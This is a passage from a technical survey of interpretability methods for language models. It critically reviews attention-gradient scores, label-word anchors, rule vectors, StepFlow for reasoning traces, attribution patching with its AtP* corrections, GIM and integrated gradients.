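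The result therefore shows that attention to label words can steer the prediction, but not that the unmodified model makes its prediction this way. It would help to compare this result with those from putting multipliers on the attention to other tokens and from adding a trained constant to each label's logit.

A compression experiment tests more directly what the label words contain. The causal mask prevents the new input from affecting the demonstrations, so a program can compute the demonstrations' hidden states once and reuse them. Wang and colleagues first kept only the states of the label words. This failed because the model preferred common words such as "the" to any of the labels. They also had to keep the states of formatting tokens such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

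With both kinds of states, GPT-J's average accuracy was 55.59%, compared with 56.82% for the full demonstrations. GPT2-XL's accuracy fell further, from 51.90% to 45.04%. As a control, the researchers replaced the label words' states with those of random words from the demonstrations and kept the best of 20 random selections. GPT-J then scored 52.34% and GPT2-XL 41.72%. In the control, GPT-J chose the same label as with the full prompt 71% of the time, compared with 89% when it had the label words' states. For GPT2-XL, the figures were 58% and 79%.

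Both models reached only about 40% accuracy when given the label words and formatting as plain text, without the rest of the demonstrations. The states therefore contain more information than the identity of the words. But the formatting tokens also come after a demonstration's text or between demonstrations, so their states may have collected some of the information too. The compressed prompts ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, with the largest gains where the demonstrations were long.

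Wang and colleagues also used their account to explain mistakes on TREC. If two label words have similar key vectors, the final position will tend to attend to both, and the model may confuse the classes. Using the distances between the keys, they correctly identified "Description" and "Entity" as the pair the model confused most, which fits their account but is another correlation.

### Rule vectors at the answer positions

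In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) proposed a different interpretation of what label words represent and tested it by activation patching. Other researchers had proposed in 2023 that a model compresses all the demonstrations into one "task vector" at the final position. Copying that vector into a prompt without demonstrations can be enough for the model to perform the task.

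Zheng and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA-7B for naming countries' capitals, where a single demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 70%. They then tried tasks in which no single demonstration defines the rule. In the main one, the model must answer 0 for strings of fewer than six characters and 1 for longer ones. LLaMA-7B needed more than seven demonstrations to get above 80%, and copying the task vector left accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing.

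In layer 14, the links with the highest attention-gradient scores ran from the answers in the demonstrations to the final position. Later demonstrations scored higher than earlier ones for capitals, but there was no such trend for string lengths. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed that each answer position holds its own "rule vector" and that the model uses all of them to make its prediction. A later version of the paper calls these local task vectors.

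To test this, they copied the states at the answer positions from a normal prompt into a prompt with different strings and random answers. On strings made up of the letters a and b, accuracy rose to 66%. The model reached 78% with normal demonstrations and 61% with the better of two versions of the task vector. Over five tests of this kind, the rule vectors recovered 43% to 71% of the gap between guessing and normal performance, and they beat the task vector in four. The exception was sorting single digits into high and low, where a task vector averaged over many prompts reached 62% and the rule vectors reached 60%.

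Changing the contents of the answer positions changes the prediction, so later layers do use those contents. The correlation between attention and prediction couldn't establish this because it involved no intervention. The patch doesn't show which links carry the information, however, since it can also reach the final position through other tokens.

The states at the answer positions also appear to hold something more abstract than a copy of the demonstration. Zheng and colleagues removed the directions that encode string length from these states. This hurt accuracy badly in early layers but had little effect in the middle layers, where patching worked best.

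### Keys and values at the label tokens

Gao and Gao (2026) give a more detailed account in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They used patching and ablation on Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, without computing attention-gradient scores, so their work is an independent check on the explanation inferred from the scores. Their prompts label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones.

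Gao and Gao found that each label token holds the identity of the label and the class of the sentence before it. At the final position, the model computes the class of the new sentence. Heads in the later layers compare this class with those stored at the label tokens, attend to the tokens whose classes match, and copy their labels. For these heads, the preceding sentence's class is in the label token's key and the label's identity is in its value.

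Two experiments on Qwen3-4B distinguish the role of the label tokens' keys from that of their values. Both measure the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt lowered the margin by 7.18, and patching only the label tokens' values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of that change. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, and patching only the label tokens' keys in the same layers lowered it by 2.35. Using a different sentence of the same class instead changed the margin by 0.08.

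These results support both parts of the account by Wang and colleagues. Label tokens collect information about the text before them, and later layers read from those tokens. However, the later heads pass the label itself to the final position, not the information the label tokens collected. The sentence's class only determines which label tokens those heads attend to.

The attention-gradient scores would spread these effects over different links. The score of a link from "foo" to the final position comes from the label the link carries. The influence of the sentence's class appears in the scores of the earlier links that wrote the class into the label token, because their gradients include the effect on later keys. $S_{wp}$ and $S_{pq}$ can therefore both be high even if no summary of the demonstrations reaches the final position.

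The layers involved also differ from those in GPT2-XL. Gao and Gao found that about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class into the label tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, patching the label tokens' keys and values in the first seven layers accounted for only 0.02 of a total effect of 0.23, while each of the next two groups of seven accounted for 0.15. So these models write the class into the label tokens mainly in the middle layers. Cutting GPT2-XL's first five layers may do damage because the models differ, or because the cut keeps more basic information from reaching the label tokens, such as what kind of prompt they are in.

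Gao and Gao also report that the heads that read from the label tokens copy nothing useful until some label has appeared twice. Before then, these heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt. The main prompts in *Label Words are Anchors* have one demonstration per class, so their labels never repeat. The scores looked much the same with two demonstrations per class, so the heads in GPT2-XL may not depend on a repeated label, at least when the labels are ordinary words.

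About two dozen other heads make the model less likely to predict the label that appeared most recently. Removing them nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased toward the latest label. Since $S_{pq}$ ignores signs, a high value doesn't necessarily mean the label words are helping.

### Step-Saliency: scores between reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they give an answer. The text can run to thousands of tokens, which makes a map of individual links unreadable. Xu and colleagues therefore pool the scores by reasoning step, a method they call Step-Saliency. Write $\hat S_{ij}$ for the normalized score of the link from token $j$ to token $i$. If step $a$ has $n_a$ tokens and step $b$ has $n_b$, the score from $a$ to $b$ is the average over all pairs of tokens:

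$$M_{ba} = \frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i \in b,\; j \in a}\hat S_{ij}$$

The question and the final summary, which contains the answer, are each a separate segment. A program uses punctuation, line breaks and the markers some models use to find the steps. In a manual check of 100 traces, the program placed 99% of the boundaries correctly.

Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same prompts in three models: GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview. They found two differences:

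- In the early layers, right traces keep a visible link to the question and to several earlier steps. Wrong traces concentrate their scores on the current step and its neighbors, a pattern the paper calls shallow lock-in.
- In the late layers, the scores of the reasoning steps decline in all traces, but faster in wrong ones. The summary then depends mostly on itself and the last few steps. The paper calls this deep decay.

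Differences in trace length could distort this comparison. If a token's scores are spread evenly, each is 0.001 over 1,000 tokens but 0.0002 over 5,000. A summary therefore looks more focused on itself after a short chain of thought than after a long one, even if the model processes both in the same way. Traces can differ in length even when the prompts are the same. This bias would exaggerate deep decay if the wrong traces were shorter and hide some of it if they were longer.

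Low scores for early steps also don't prove that the model has lost their content. If the model restates its intermediate results in the last step, it has less need to read the earlier steps directly.

### StepFlow: changing attention and hidden states

Xu and colleagues followed the diagnosis with StepFlow, an intervention that works during text generation and requires no retraining. In the first quarter of the layers, it guarantees a minimum share of attention for the question while the model is reasoning, and for the reasoning while the model is writing the summary. The minimum is 15%, or less if the protected part is very short compared with the part being written. Suppose a head puts 5% of its attention on the question, 85% on the reasoning so far and 10% on other tokens. StepFlow changes the first two shares to 15% and 75%.

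In the last quarter of the layers, StepFlow averages the value vectors of the step that has just ended, multiplies the result by 0.06 and adds it to the residual stream at the first token of the next step.

StepFlow improved results for all six model settings on all six benchmarks. The table shows percent accuracy before and after StepFlow on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

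| Model | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 39.2 → 43.8 | 49.1 → 57.6 | 37.6 → 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 50.2 → 57.7 | 59.1 → 63.1 | 53.1 → 59.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 54.9 → 66.7 | 62.1 → 64.5 | 57.2 → 63.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 39.1 → 46.5 | 57.1 → 64.0 | 52.4 → 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 62.0 → 69.2 | 65.2 → 70.3 | 70.0 → 79.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 40.0 → 48.0 | 58.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 50.3 |

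The smallest gain was 0.3 points, for R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, where the model already scored 93.9%. StepFlow makes generation about a third slower. Using the same extra computation for longer reasoning raised R1-Distill-32B's average on AIME24 and AIME25 from 63.8% to 65.0%, while StepFlow raised it to 70.6%.

The AIME results are probably less certain than the paper suggests. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort without StepFlow, the paper reports a 95% interval of 58 to 66% on AIME25, calculated by resampling problems. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so an interval that narrow would require the model's accuracy to have a standard deviation of just 11 points across problems, but models typically solve some competition problems almost every time and others almost never.

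Even if the gains are real, they support the diagnosis only indirectly, because StepFlow changes attention weights and hidden states without computing attention-gradient scores while it runs. Xu and colleagues use attention as a substitute, since the scores would require a backward pass for each new token.

StepFlow's changes also only partly match the two patterns. During the reasoning, StepFlow moves attention from all the reasoning tokens to the question. Earlier steps lose attention in the same proportion as the current step, even though the diagnosis was partly that earlier steps were neglected. In the late layers, StepFlow carries information only from one step to the next.

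After the intervention, the scores on wrong AIME25 traces shifted in the expected direction, with less weight on the current step in the early layers and more on the question. Some of this shift is automatic, because the attention weight is a factor in the score and raising attention to the question therefore tends to raise the question's scores.

Xu and colleagues argue that the gains are too specific to come from a generic improvement, partly because StepFlow works best in the first and last quarter of the layers and less well when they extend it to a third or a half. But the wider ranges include the narrower ones, so this comparison shows that intervening in more layers helps less. Swapping the two components between early and late layers would better test whether location matters.

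They also classified the errors that StepFlow corrected on the AIME problems. In one, the model correctly derived a term of +36 sin θ but left it out when combining terms, so it answered 593 instead of 540. Dropped results like this one and forgotten premises made up 72% of the corrected errors, while conceptual errors made up 10 to 14%. The researchers take this as evidence that StepFlow corrects such lapses at five to seven times the rate of conceptual errors. But these percentages are shares of the corrected errors, and calculating rates would also require knowing how common each type was before correction.

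A worked example from GPQA-Diamond is unconvincing. Both traces reach an expression equal to about 0.83, which is option C. The original model answers A, and with StepFlow it answers B, which the paper marks as correct.

The best evidence for a specific effect comes from a test in which Xu and colleagues replaced the detected step boundaries with random ones. Most of the gain on GPQA-Diamond disappeared, with GPT-OSS-20B falling from 70.3% to 66.8%, almost the same as the 66.7% it reached with only the early-layer component. The late-layer component therefore seems to help only if it acts at real transitions between steps. This suggests that the structure of the reasoning matters, but it doesn't show that the scores identified the cause of the errors. Xu and colleagues call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved".

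### Process labels in safety judgments

Jiang and colleagues applied the label-word analysis to labels that the model writes itself. They fine-tuned five models of 6 to 9 billion parameters to judge the safety of a described scene. Each model first marks every clause of the description as negative, neutral or positive, then predicts one of five risk levels. In the early layers of Llama2-7B, links from a clause to its mark had the highest average scores. In the late layers, links from the marks to the final prediction accounted for almost all of the total score. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the marks act as anchors.

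That comparison has the same built-in trend as the one between $S_{wp}$ and $S_{pq}$, but Jiang and colleagues also compared different links into the final position, which is fairer. The words right before the answer, such as "Final risk level:", had 60 to 80% of the total in both the early and the late layers, so the late layers drew mainly on those words. The marks had the largest share only in the middle layers, at just over 40%.

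Jiang and colleagues used the blocking method to test the role of these introductory words. The models then occasionally answered with words that were not among the five risk levels. This matches the compression experiment on GPT2-XL, which failed without the formatting tokens.

The paper's evidence about the marks consists of the scores and a correlation. Attention to the marks predicted the risk level with an AUC-ROC above 0.7 in most layers, but so did attention to the ordinary text of the clauses, which had low scores throughout. Both measures sum the attention over all clauses with the same mark, so they partly reflect how many negative clauses the scene has. A high AUC-ROC is therefore weak evidence that the model gets its answer from the marks.

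### METER: evidence and distraction in causal reasoning

Li and colleagues used the scores to study why models fail on METER, their benchmark of causal reasoning. It has 4,145 passages, each with three questions. One asks for the cause or effect of an event, another what a new action would lead to, and the third what would have happened if the past had been different. For 500 items, annotators marked the evidence needed to answer.

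When Qwen3-4B got a question about causes and effects wrong, the score from the evidence to the selected option averaged 0.125, about a quarter lower than for right answers. The score from the rest of the passage averaged 0.126, about a third higher. This fits the kind of mistake the model made most often, as it chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage in 55% of its wrong answers. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same differences. On the two harder types of question, the evidence scored lower, at about 0.11, even when the answers were right. Li and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the question and on background knowledge on these questions.

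Researchers checked the scores by setting the attention weights from the options to the evidence to zero. Doing this in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy on questions about causes and effects from 82.7% to 57.9%, but made almost no difference on the harder questions. Doing it in the remaining layers changed nothing for any type of question. The links from evidence to options are therefore important for finding causes and effects. But 57.9% is still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the model must also get information about the answer by other routes, such as through the question.

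The cut doesn't test the comparison between right and wrong answers. The model might make mistakes because it uses the evidence too little, or difficult passages might cause both the low use and the mistakes. Li and colleagues also tried repeating the evidence as a separate part of the prompt. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the scores from the evidence rose slightly. But repeating the evidence also marks the relevant sentences for the model, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

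The size of the scores did not reliably predict how much cutting the links would affect accuracy. Across both right and wrong answers, the evidence scored an average of 0.142 on questions about causes and effects and 0.097 on questions about new actions. The second figure is about two-thirds of the first, but cutting the links lowered accuracy by 25 points on one type of question and by almost nothing on the other. The scores estimate changes in the loss, and smaller changes can leave accuracy unaffected. Normalizing the scores may also contribute to the mismatch.

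## Where the first-order estimate fails

An attention-gradient score uses the slope of the target at the current attention weight to predict the effect of cutting a link. Researchers have rarely checked this prediction link by link, but they have tested the same kind of estimate on other parts of language models. Most of these tests are of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation instead of removing it.

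### Attribution patching

Write $a$ for an activation on one prompt and $a'$ for the value that activation patching copies in from a second prompt. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in the target $T$ from the gradient on the first prompt:

$$\Delta T \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial T}{\partial a}$$

A forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model. Patching would take a separate forward pass for each activation, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

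For an attention weight $A_{ij}$, the estimate is $(A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,G_{ij}$, where $A'_{ij}$ is the new weight and $G_{ij}$ is the gradient with respect to $A_{ij}$. If the new weight is zero, this becomes $-A_{ij}G_{ij}$, the predicted effect of cutting the link. The attention-gradient score is therefore, apart from its sign, attribution patching with zero as the counterfactual value.

When the new weights come from a second prompt, a link's score depends only on how its weight changes between the prompts. A link with the same weight in both scores zero, even if it carries the answer. But each row of weights sums to 1 in both prompts, so the changes in a row sum to zero, and any component shared by all the value vectors drops out of the row's total.

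Both methods need a target whose gradient isn't zero. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the original and patched output probabilities. This divergence is zero for the unmodified model and can't be negative, so the unmodified model is at a minimum. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the gradient is zero there, so attribution patching doesn't work.

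### How closely the estimates match real patching

In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues compared the estimated and measured effects of patching each edge between components. An edge connects a head or MLP to a later one that takes its output as input, whereas an attention link connects positions. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

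Attribution patching's estimates are unreliable for individual edges, but the regression doesn't show that they are generally too large. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take as a sign that the method makes effects look twice as large as they are, but scatter also lowers the slope of a regression line. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and with that correlation, a slope of 0.531 means that the estimates and the measurements have almost the same spread.

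One outlier shows how such an error arises. Syed and colleagues moved the edge's activation gradually from its original value to the patched one and recorded the logit difference along the way. The curve's slope declined as the activation moved, so the starting slope predicted a much larger increase than the slight one the full patch produced. The curves for the other outliers they examined were also concave.

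Despite these errors, ranking edges by their estimates recovered known circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. To do well on this test, a method only has to rank important edges above unimportant ones, so its scores can still have large errors. The known circuits are also imperfect, since researchers found them by hand. Selecting edges by attribution patching and then running ACDC on them worked better than attribution patching alone.

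The error depends heavily on the model and the task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) expressed the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects as a percentage of the range of measured effects. On prompts of the Mary-and-John type, this error was 18% for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. On factual recall, it was 53% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of later layers.

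In GPT-2 small, nonlinearities other than layer normalization seem to cause most of the error in attribution patching. Layer normalization is a plausible source because it rescales the whole residual stream whenever one part of it changes. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalization than in the original.

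Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects in two models that control robots. Estimated and measured effects agreed well in one model, but their correlation was only 0.089 in the other, $\pi_{0.5}$. For changes to the direction named in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

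The errors follow patterns. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. The same components had large errors on other prompts for the same task, and many errors on a single prompt had the same sign. A few exact measurements can therefore help correct the remaining estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this correction made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates.

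### Saturated attention

Many of the effects that attribution patching misses involve queries and keys, whose influence passes through the softmax. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, with 99% of its attention on "When" and 1% on "Mary". A patch gives "Mary" a new key, which raises its attention score before softmax by 6. The slope of its attention weight with respect to that score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the first-order estimate of the increase is 0.059. The weight actually rises to 0.80, an increase of 0.79.

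If the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights are 0 for "When" and −2 for "Mary", the patch lowers the loss by about 1.59. The first-order estimate from the gradient with respect to the key is a drop of only 0.12. The original weight is in the flat part of the softmax, where small changes to the score barely change it, but the patch moves it across the steep part.

The first-order estimate is too large when the attention weight starts on the steep part of the softmax curve. From a weight of 0.5, the same patch gives a predicted weight of 2, although attention weights can't exceed 1.

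Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights after the patch and using the gradient only from the weights onward. For a patched query at position $i$, the estimate is

$$\Delta T \approx \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,G_{ij}$$

A patched key affects every position that can read from it, so its estimate also sums over $i$. Recomputing every row separately for every key would be slow on a long prompt. But a new key at position $j$ changes only one attention score in each row, so the other weights keep their proportions. The sum for one row then reduces to

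$$\frac{A'_{ij} - A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ij}}\,(G_{ij} - \bar G_i)$$

where $\bar G_i$ is the attention-weighted average gradient in the row. In the example, this is 0.793/0.99 × (−2 + 0.02), or −1.59, which matches the drop in loss. Setting $A'_{ij}$ to zero gives the formula for blocking a link and rescaling the other weights. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

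Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by their estimates, patched them in that order and counted how many forward passes it took to find those with the largest real effects. On a prompt about cities and countries, plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B low. The softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement. The tests compared rankings, so they don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

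Saturation does not directly distort the attention-gradient score, because the head's output is exactly linear in its attention weights. The link to "Mary" has a score of 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02, which correctly reflects how little it currently contributes. The score does not estimate how much the head could contribute if a new key drew its attention to "Mary".

The scores of links in earlier layers can still be wrong, because their gradients pass back through the softmax of every later head. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the S-Inhibition heads influence the prediction by changing the Name Movers' queries. If a Name Mover already puts nearly all its attention on "Mary", a slight change to its query barely changes that attention, so this path adds little to the scores of the links into the S-Inhibition heads. But cutting one of those links might shift the Name Mover's attention to "John".

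The softmax correction can handle such paths, but only if the program recomputes the later attention weights separately for each earlier component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that, on short prompts, this multiplies the computation for edges into queries and keys by roughly half the number of tokens.

### Cancelling paths

A component can affect the target directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. For example, some attention heads suppress what earlier layers wrote, and they suppress less when an experimenter removes it.

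Suppose a component raises the correct logit by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through what that layer adds to the residual stream. Write $\widehat{\Delta T}_\ell$ for the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The combined score is

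$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\widehat{\Delta T}_\ell\big|$$

The sum has one term for each layer, but blocking the component's own layer always gives zero, so the formula divides by $L-1$. If the model in the example has 12 layers, blocking the layer with the indirect effect gives 1.00, and blocking each of the ten remaining layers gives 0.01. The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10.

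The match with the true effect is a coincidence. If the two effects cancelled exactly, GradDrop would still give 0.09, even though removing the component would change nothing. GradDrop therefore works better for finding candidates than for estimating effects. This suits the procedure of Kramár and colleagues, which exposes false positives by patching the highest-ranked components afterward.

Kramár and colleagues looked closely at three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranking GradDrop improved the most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits with large effects nearly cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation varies from prompt to prompt.

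This problem affects the attention-gradient score itself. The gradient at a head's output combines every path from that position to the target, so the score of a link that carries "Mary" includes both the direct boost to the logit and any later suppression. Links in the last layer are less affected because no attention heads come after them.

GradDrop changes only the backward pass, so it would also work for attention weights. Each of the $L$ passes would give every link a score, and the formula would combine the absolute values of these scores. But the combined scores would have no sign, and those of a head's links would no longer sum to the derivative for the whole head.

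Even after both corrections, which Kramár and colleagues together call AtP\*, the estimate can miss some large effects. They add a statistical check on the components that rank too low for individual patching. They patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average effect of subsets that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's effect, and a t-test gives an upper limit on what the ranking may have missed. Cutting random sets of attention links would provide a similar check.

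### Self-repair in attention

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which gradients with respect to queries and keys vanish although the tokens clearly matter. A head attends to three tokens with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and scalar values (1, 1, 0), so its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the target is this output, the gradients with respect to the weights are the values.

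The attention-gradient scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The attention-weighted average gradient in the row is 1, so the gradients before softmax are 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 for each of the first two tokens and 0 × (0 − 1) = 0 for the third. The table shows what different interventions do.

| Intervention | Weights afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Set the first weight to zero | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
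| Block the first link before softmax | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Set the first two weights to zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Block the first two links before softmax | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

When two attention links supply the same value, blocking one before softmax shifts its attention to the other, which still supplies that value. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They prove that the gradient with respect to the pre-softmax attention scores is close to zero whenever all the tokens with substantial attention weights contribute equally to the target per unit of attention.

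Self-repair differs from saturation because the gradient correctly predicts that blocking one link changes nothing. The two links matter only jointly, and testing one link at a time can't detect that. The softmax correction in AtP\* also gives zero here, which is correct if the goal is to predict the effect of a single patch. The AtP\* formula includes the change in every weight of the row, so it does account for the normalization in the softmax, although Edin and colleagues write that it doesn't.

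Edin and colleagues argue that both tokens deserve credit anyway. They compare the tokens to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. Both soldiers are responsible, although removing one shot would not have saved the prisoner. By contrast, a component that starts to contribute only after another is removed should get no credit.

The plain attention-gradient score divides the credit this way, giving 0.5 to each link. This is also each link's Shapley value if the payoff for a group of links is the head's output when all other links are blocked. Blocking the first two links together lowers the output by 1, so each gets half. But 0.5 is the wrong prediction for how much the output drops when a single link is blocked with rescaling, because the output stays at 1.

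Self-repair can still lower the scores of earlier links that helped create the keys. In the circuit that Gao and Gao found, the class stored in each label token helps determine where later heads attend. If two demonstrations have the same class and label, the later heads can read the answer from either one. The links that wrote the class into one label token may then score close to zero, because without them the later heads would read the other token instead.

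### GIM's changes to the backward pass

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), the method of Edin and colleagues, leaves the forward pass unchanged but alters backpropagation in three ways:

- It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even.
- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant. Removing a component can otherwise shrink the residual vector, which makes the normalization amplify what is left.
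- It divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as attention weights and values. For a product $xy$, ordinary gradient × input would assign the full amount $xy$ to both factors, counting it twice.

The higher temperature makes no difference if the third weight in the example is exactly zero, because that weight stays zero at any temperature. Suppose instead the weights are (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). At a temperature of 2, the value GIM uses, they become about (0.467, 0.467, 0.066). The gradient for each of the first two attention scores rises from 0.005 to 0.015, because the third token, whose value is different, now gets more weight. The gradient is still small compared with the link scores of 0.495.

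Raising the temperature also counteracts ordinary saturation, so its effect isn't specific to self-repair. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and values of 1 and 0, no second token could take over, yet the gradient for the first attention score still rises from 0.010 to 0.041. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature change affects backpropagation in several ways, and that they can't establish that reducing self-repair is what improves the results.

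They do show that self-repair occurs in real models. They selected attention rows where several tokens contributed to the output, then removed the two largest attention scores, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They estimated these effects from the new attention weights and the original gradients, without rerunning the later layers. This prevents other components from compensating, but it doesn't show how much self-repair in attention affects the final output.

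Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. In one test, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with spaces and averaged the relative drop in the model's output, where a larger drop is better. The table gives results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, for the five models on which they also tested GIM's changes separately. GIM takes the division by 2 from AttnLRP, an earlier method.

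| Model | Gradient × input | GIM without temperature change | Full GIM | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.42 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Full GIM beats gradient × input on all five models, but most of the gain comes from the two changes other than the temperature change. The temperature change is the only one aimed at attention self-repair. It adds at most 0.03, and it lowers the result for Qwen-2.5 1.5B by 0.11. That model's gradients were about a hundred times as large as those of the other models, but Edin and colleagues could not confirm that this caused the drop. They also chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on FEVER and one other dataset, so the small gain in the first row is not independent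 evidence that the change helps.

GIM did best on most combinations of model and dataset, though AttnLRP did best on several. Edin and colleagues also scored internal representations layer by layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, GIM was clearly better than attribution patching and the softmax correction from AtP\* in the early layers, but integrated gradients was slightly better than GIM in the middle and late layers.

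GIM is much worse at predicting the effects of patching single heads. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on Mary-and-John prompts, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for the plain method. This is not surprising, since GIM is designed to give credit to components whose removal changes little. Its gradients could be used in attention-gradient scores, but the scores would no longer estimate the effect of cutting one link.

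### The missing test for attention weights

None of these studies measures how far the attention-gradient score is from the effect that cutting a link has on the model's final output. Syed and colleagues tested edges between components. Kramár and colleagues tested queries, keys, values, head outputs and neurons, and Zhang and Wang tested heads and MLPs. Wahba and colleagues come closest, but their near-perfect correlations are for the logit right after the head's own layer, so they exclude any effects through later layers.

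The results for whole heads suggest that the estimate should often be more accurate for single links. Cutting a link usually changes the head's output less than removing the whole head does, and the estimate is proportional to that change, while its leading error is proportional to the change squared. If a link supplies a tenth of a head's output at one position and its vector points in the same direction as the rest, the relative error should be about a tenth of the relative error for removing the entire output there. This advantage disappears if the head's links carry large vectors that cancel each other, because cutting one of them can change the output more than removing the whole head.

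Experiments such as those on METER and in *Label Words are Anchors* cut links in several layers at once, so interactions between links can produce a large error even if each separate estimate is accurate.

On the Mary-and-John prompt, GPT-2 small has few enough links that the estimate could be tested directly by cutting each one and comparing the change in loss with the link's score. Repeating the test with each link blocked before softmax would also show how often self-repair makes the two interventions give different results.

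## Correcting the estimate with path integrals and second-order terms

Researchers have tried to correct the first-order estimate by averaging the slope over the whole change or by adding the curvature term from the Taylor expansion. Both corrections take extra passes through the model, so a fair comparison has to include the computation needed to make the change and measure the result directly.

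### Averaging the gradient along a path

The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so gradient × input assigns x an attribution of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to motivate integrated gradients.

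Their method moves the input step by step from a baseline to its actual value and averages the gradients along the way. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, which is the true effect. For an input $x$ with several entries and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of entry $k$ is

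$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

A program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The exact attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so comparing the computed total with this difference shows whether there were enough steps.

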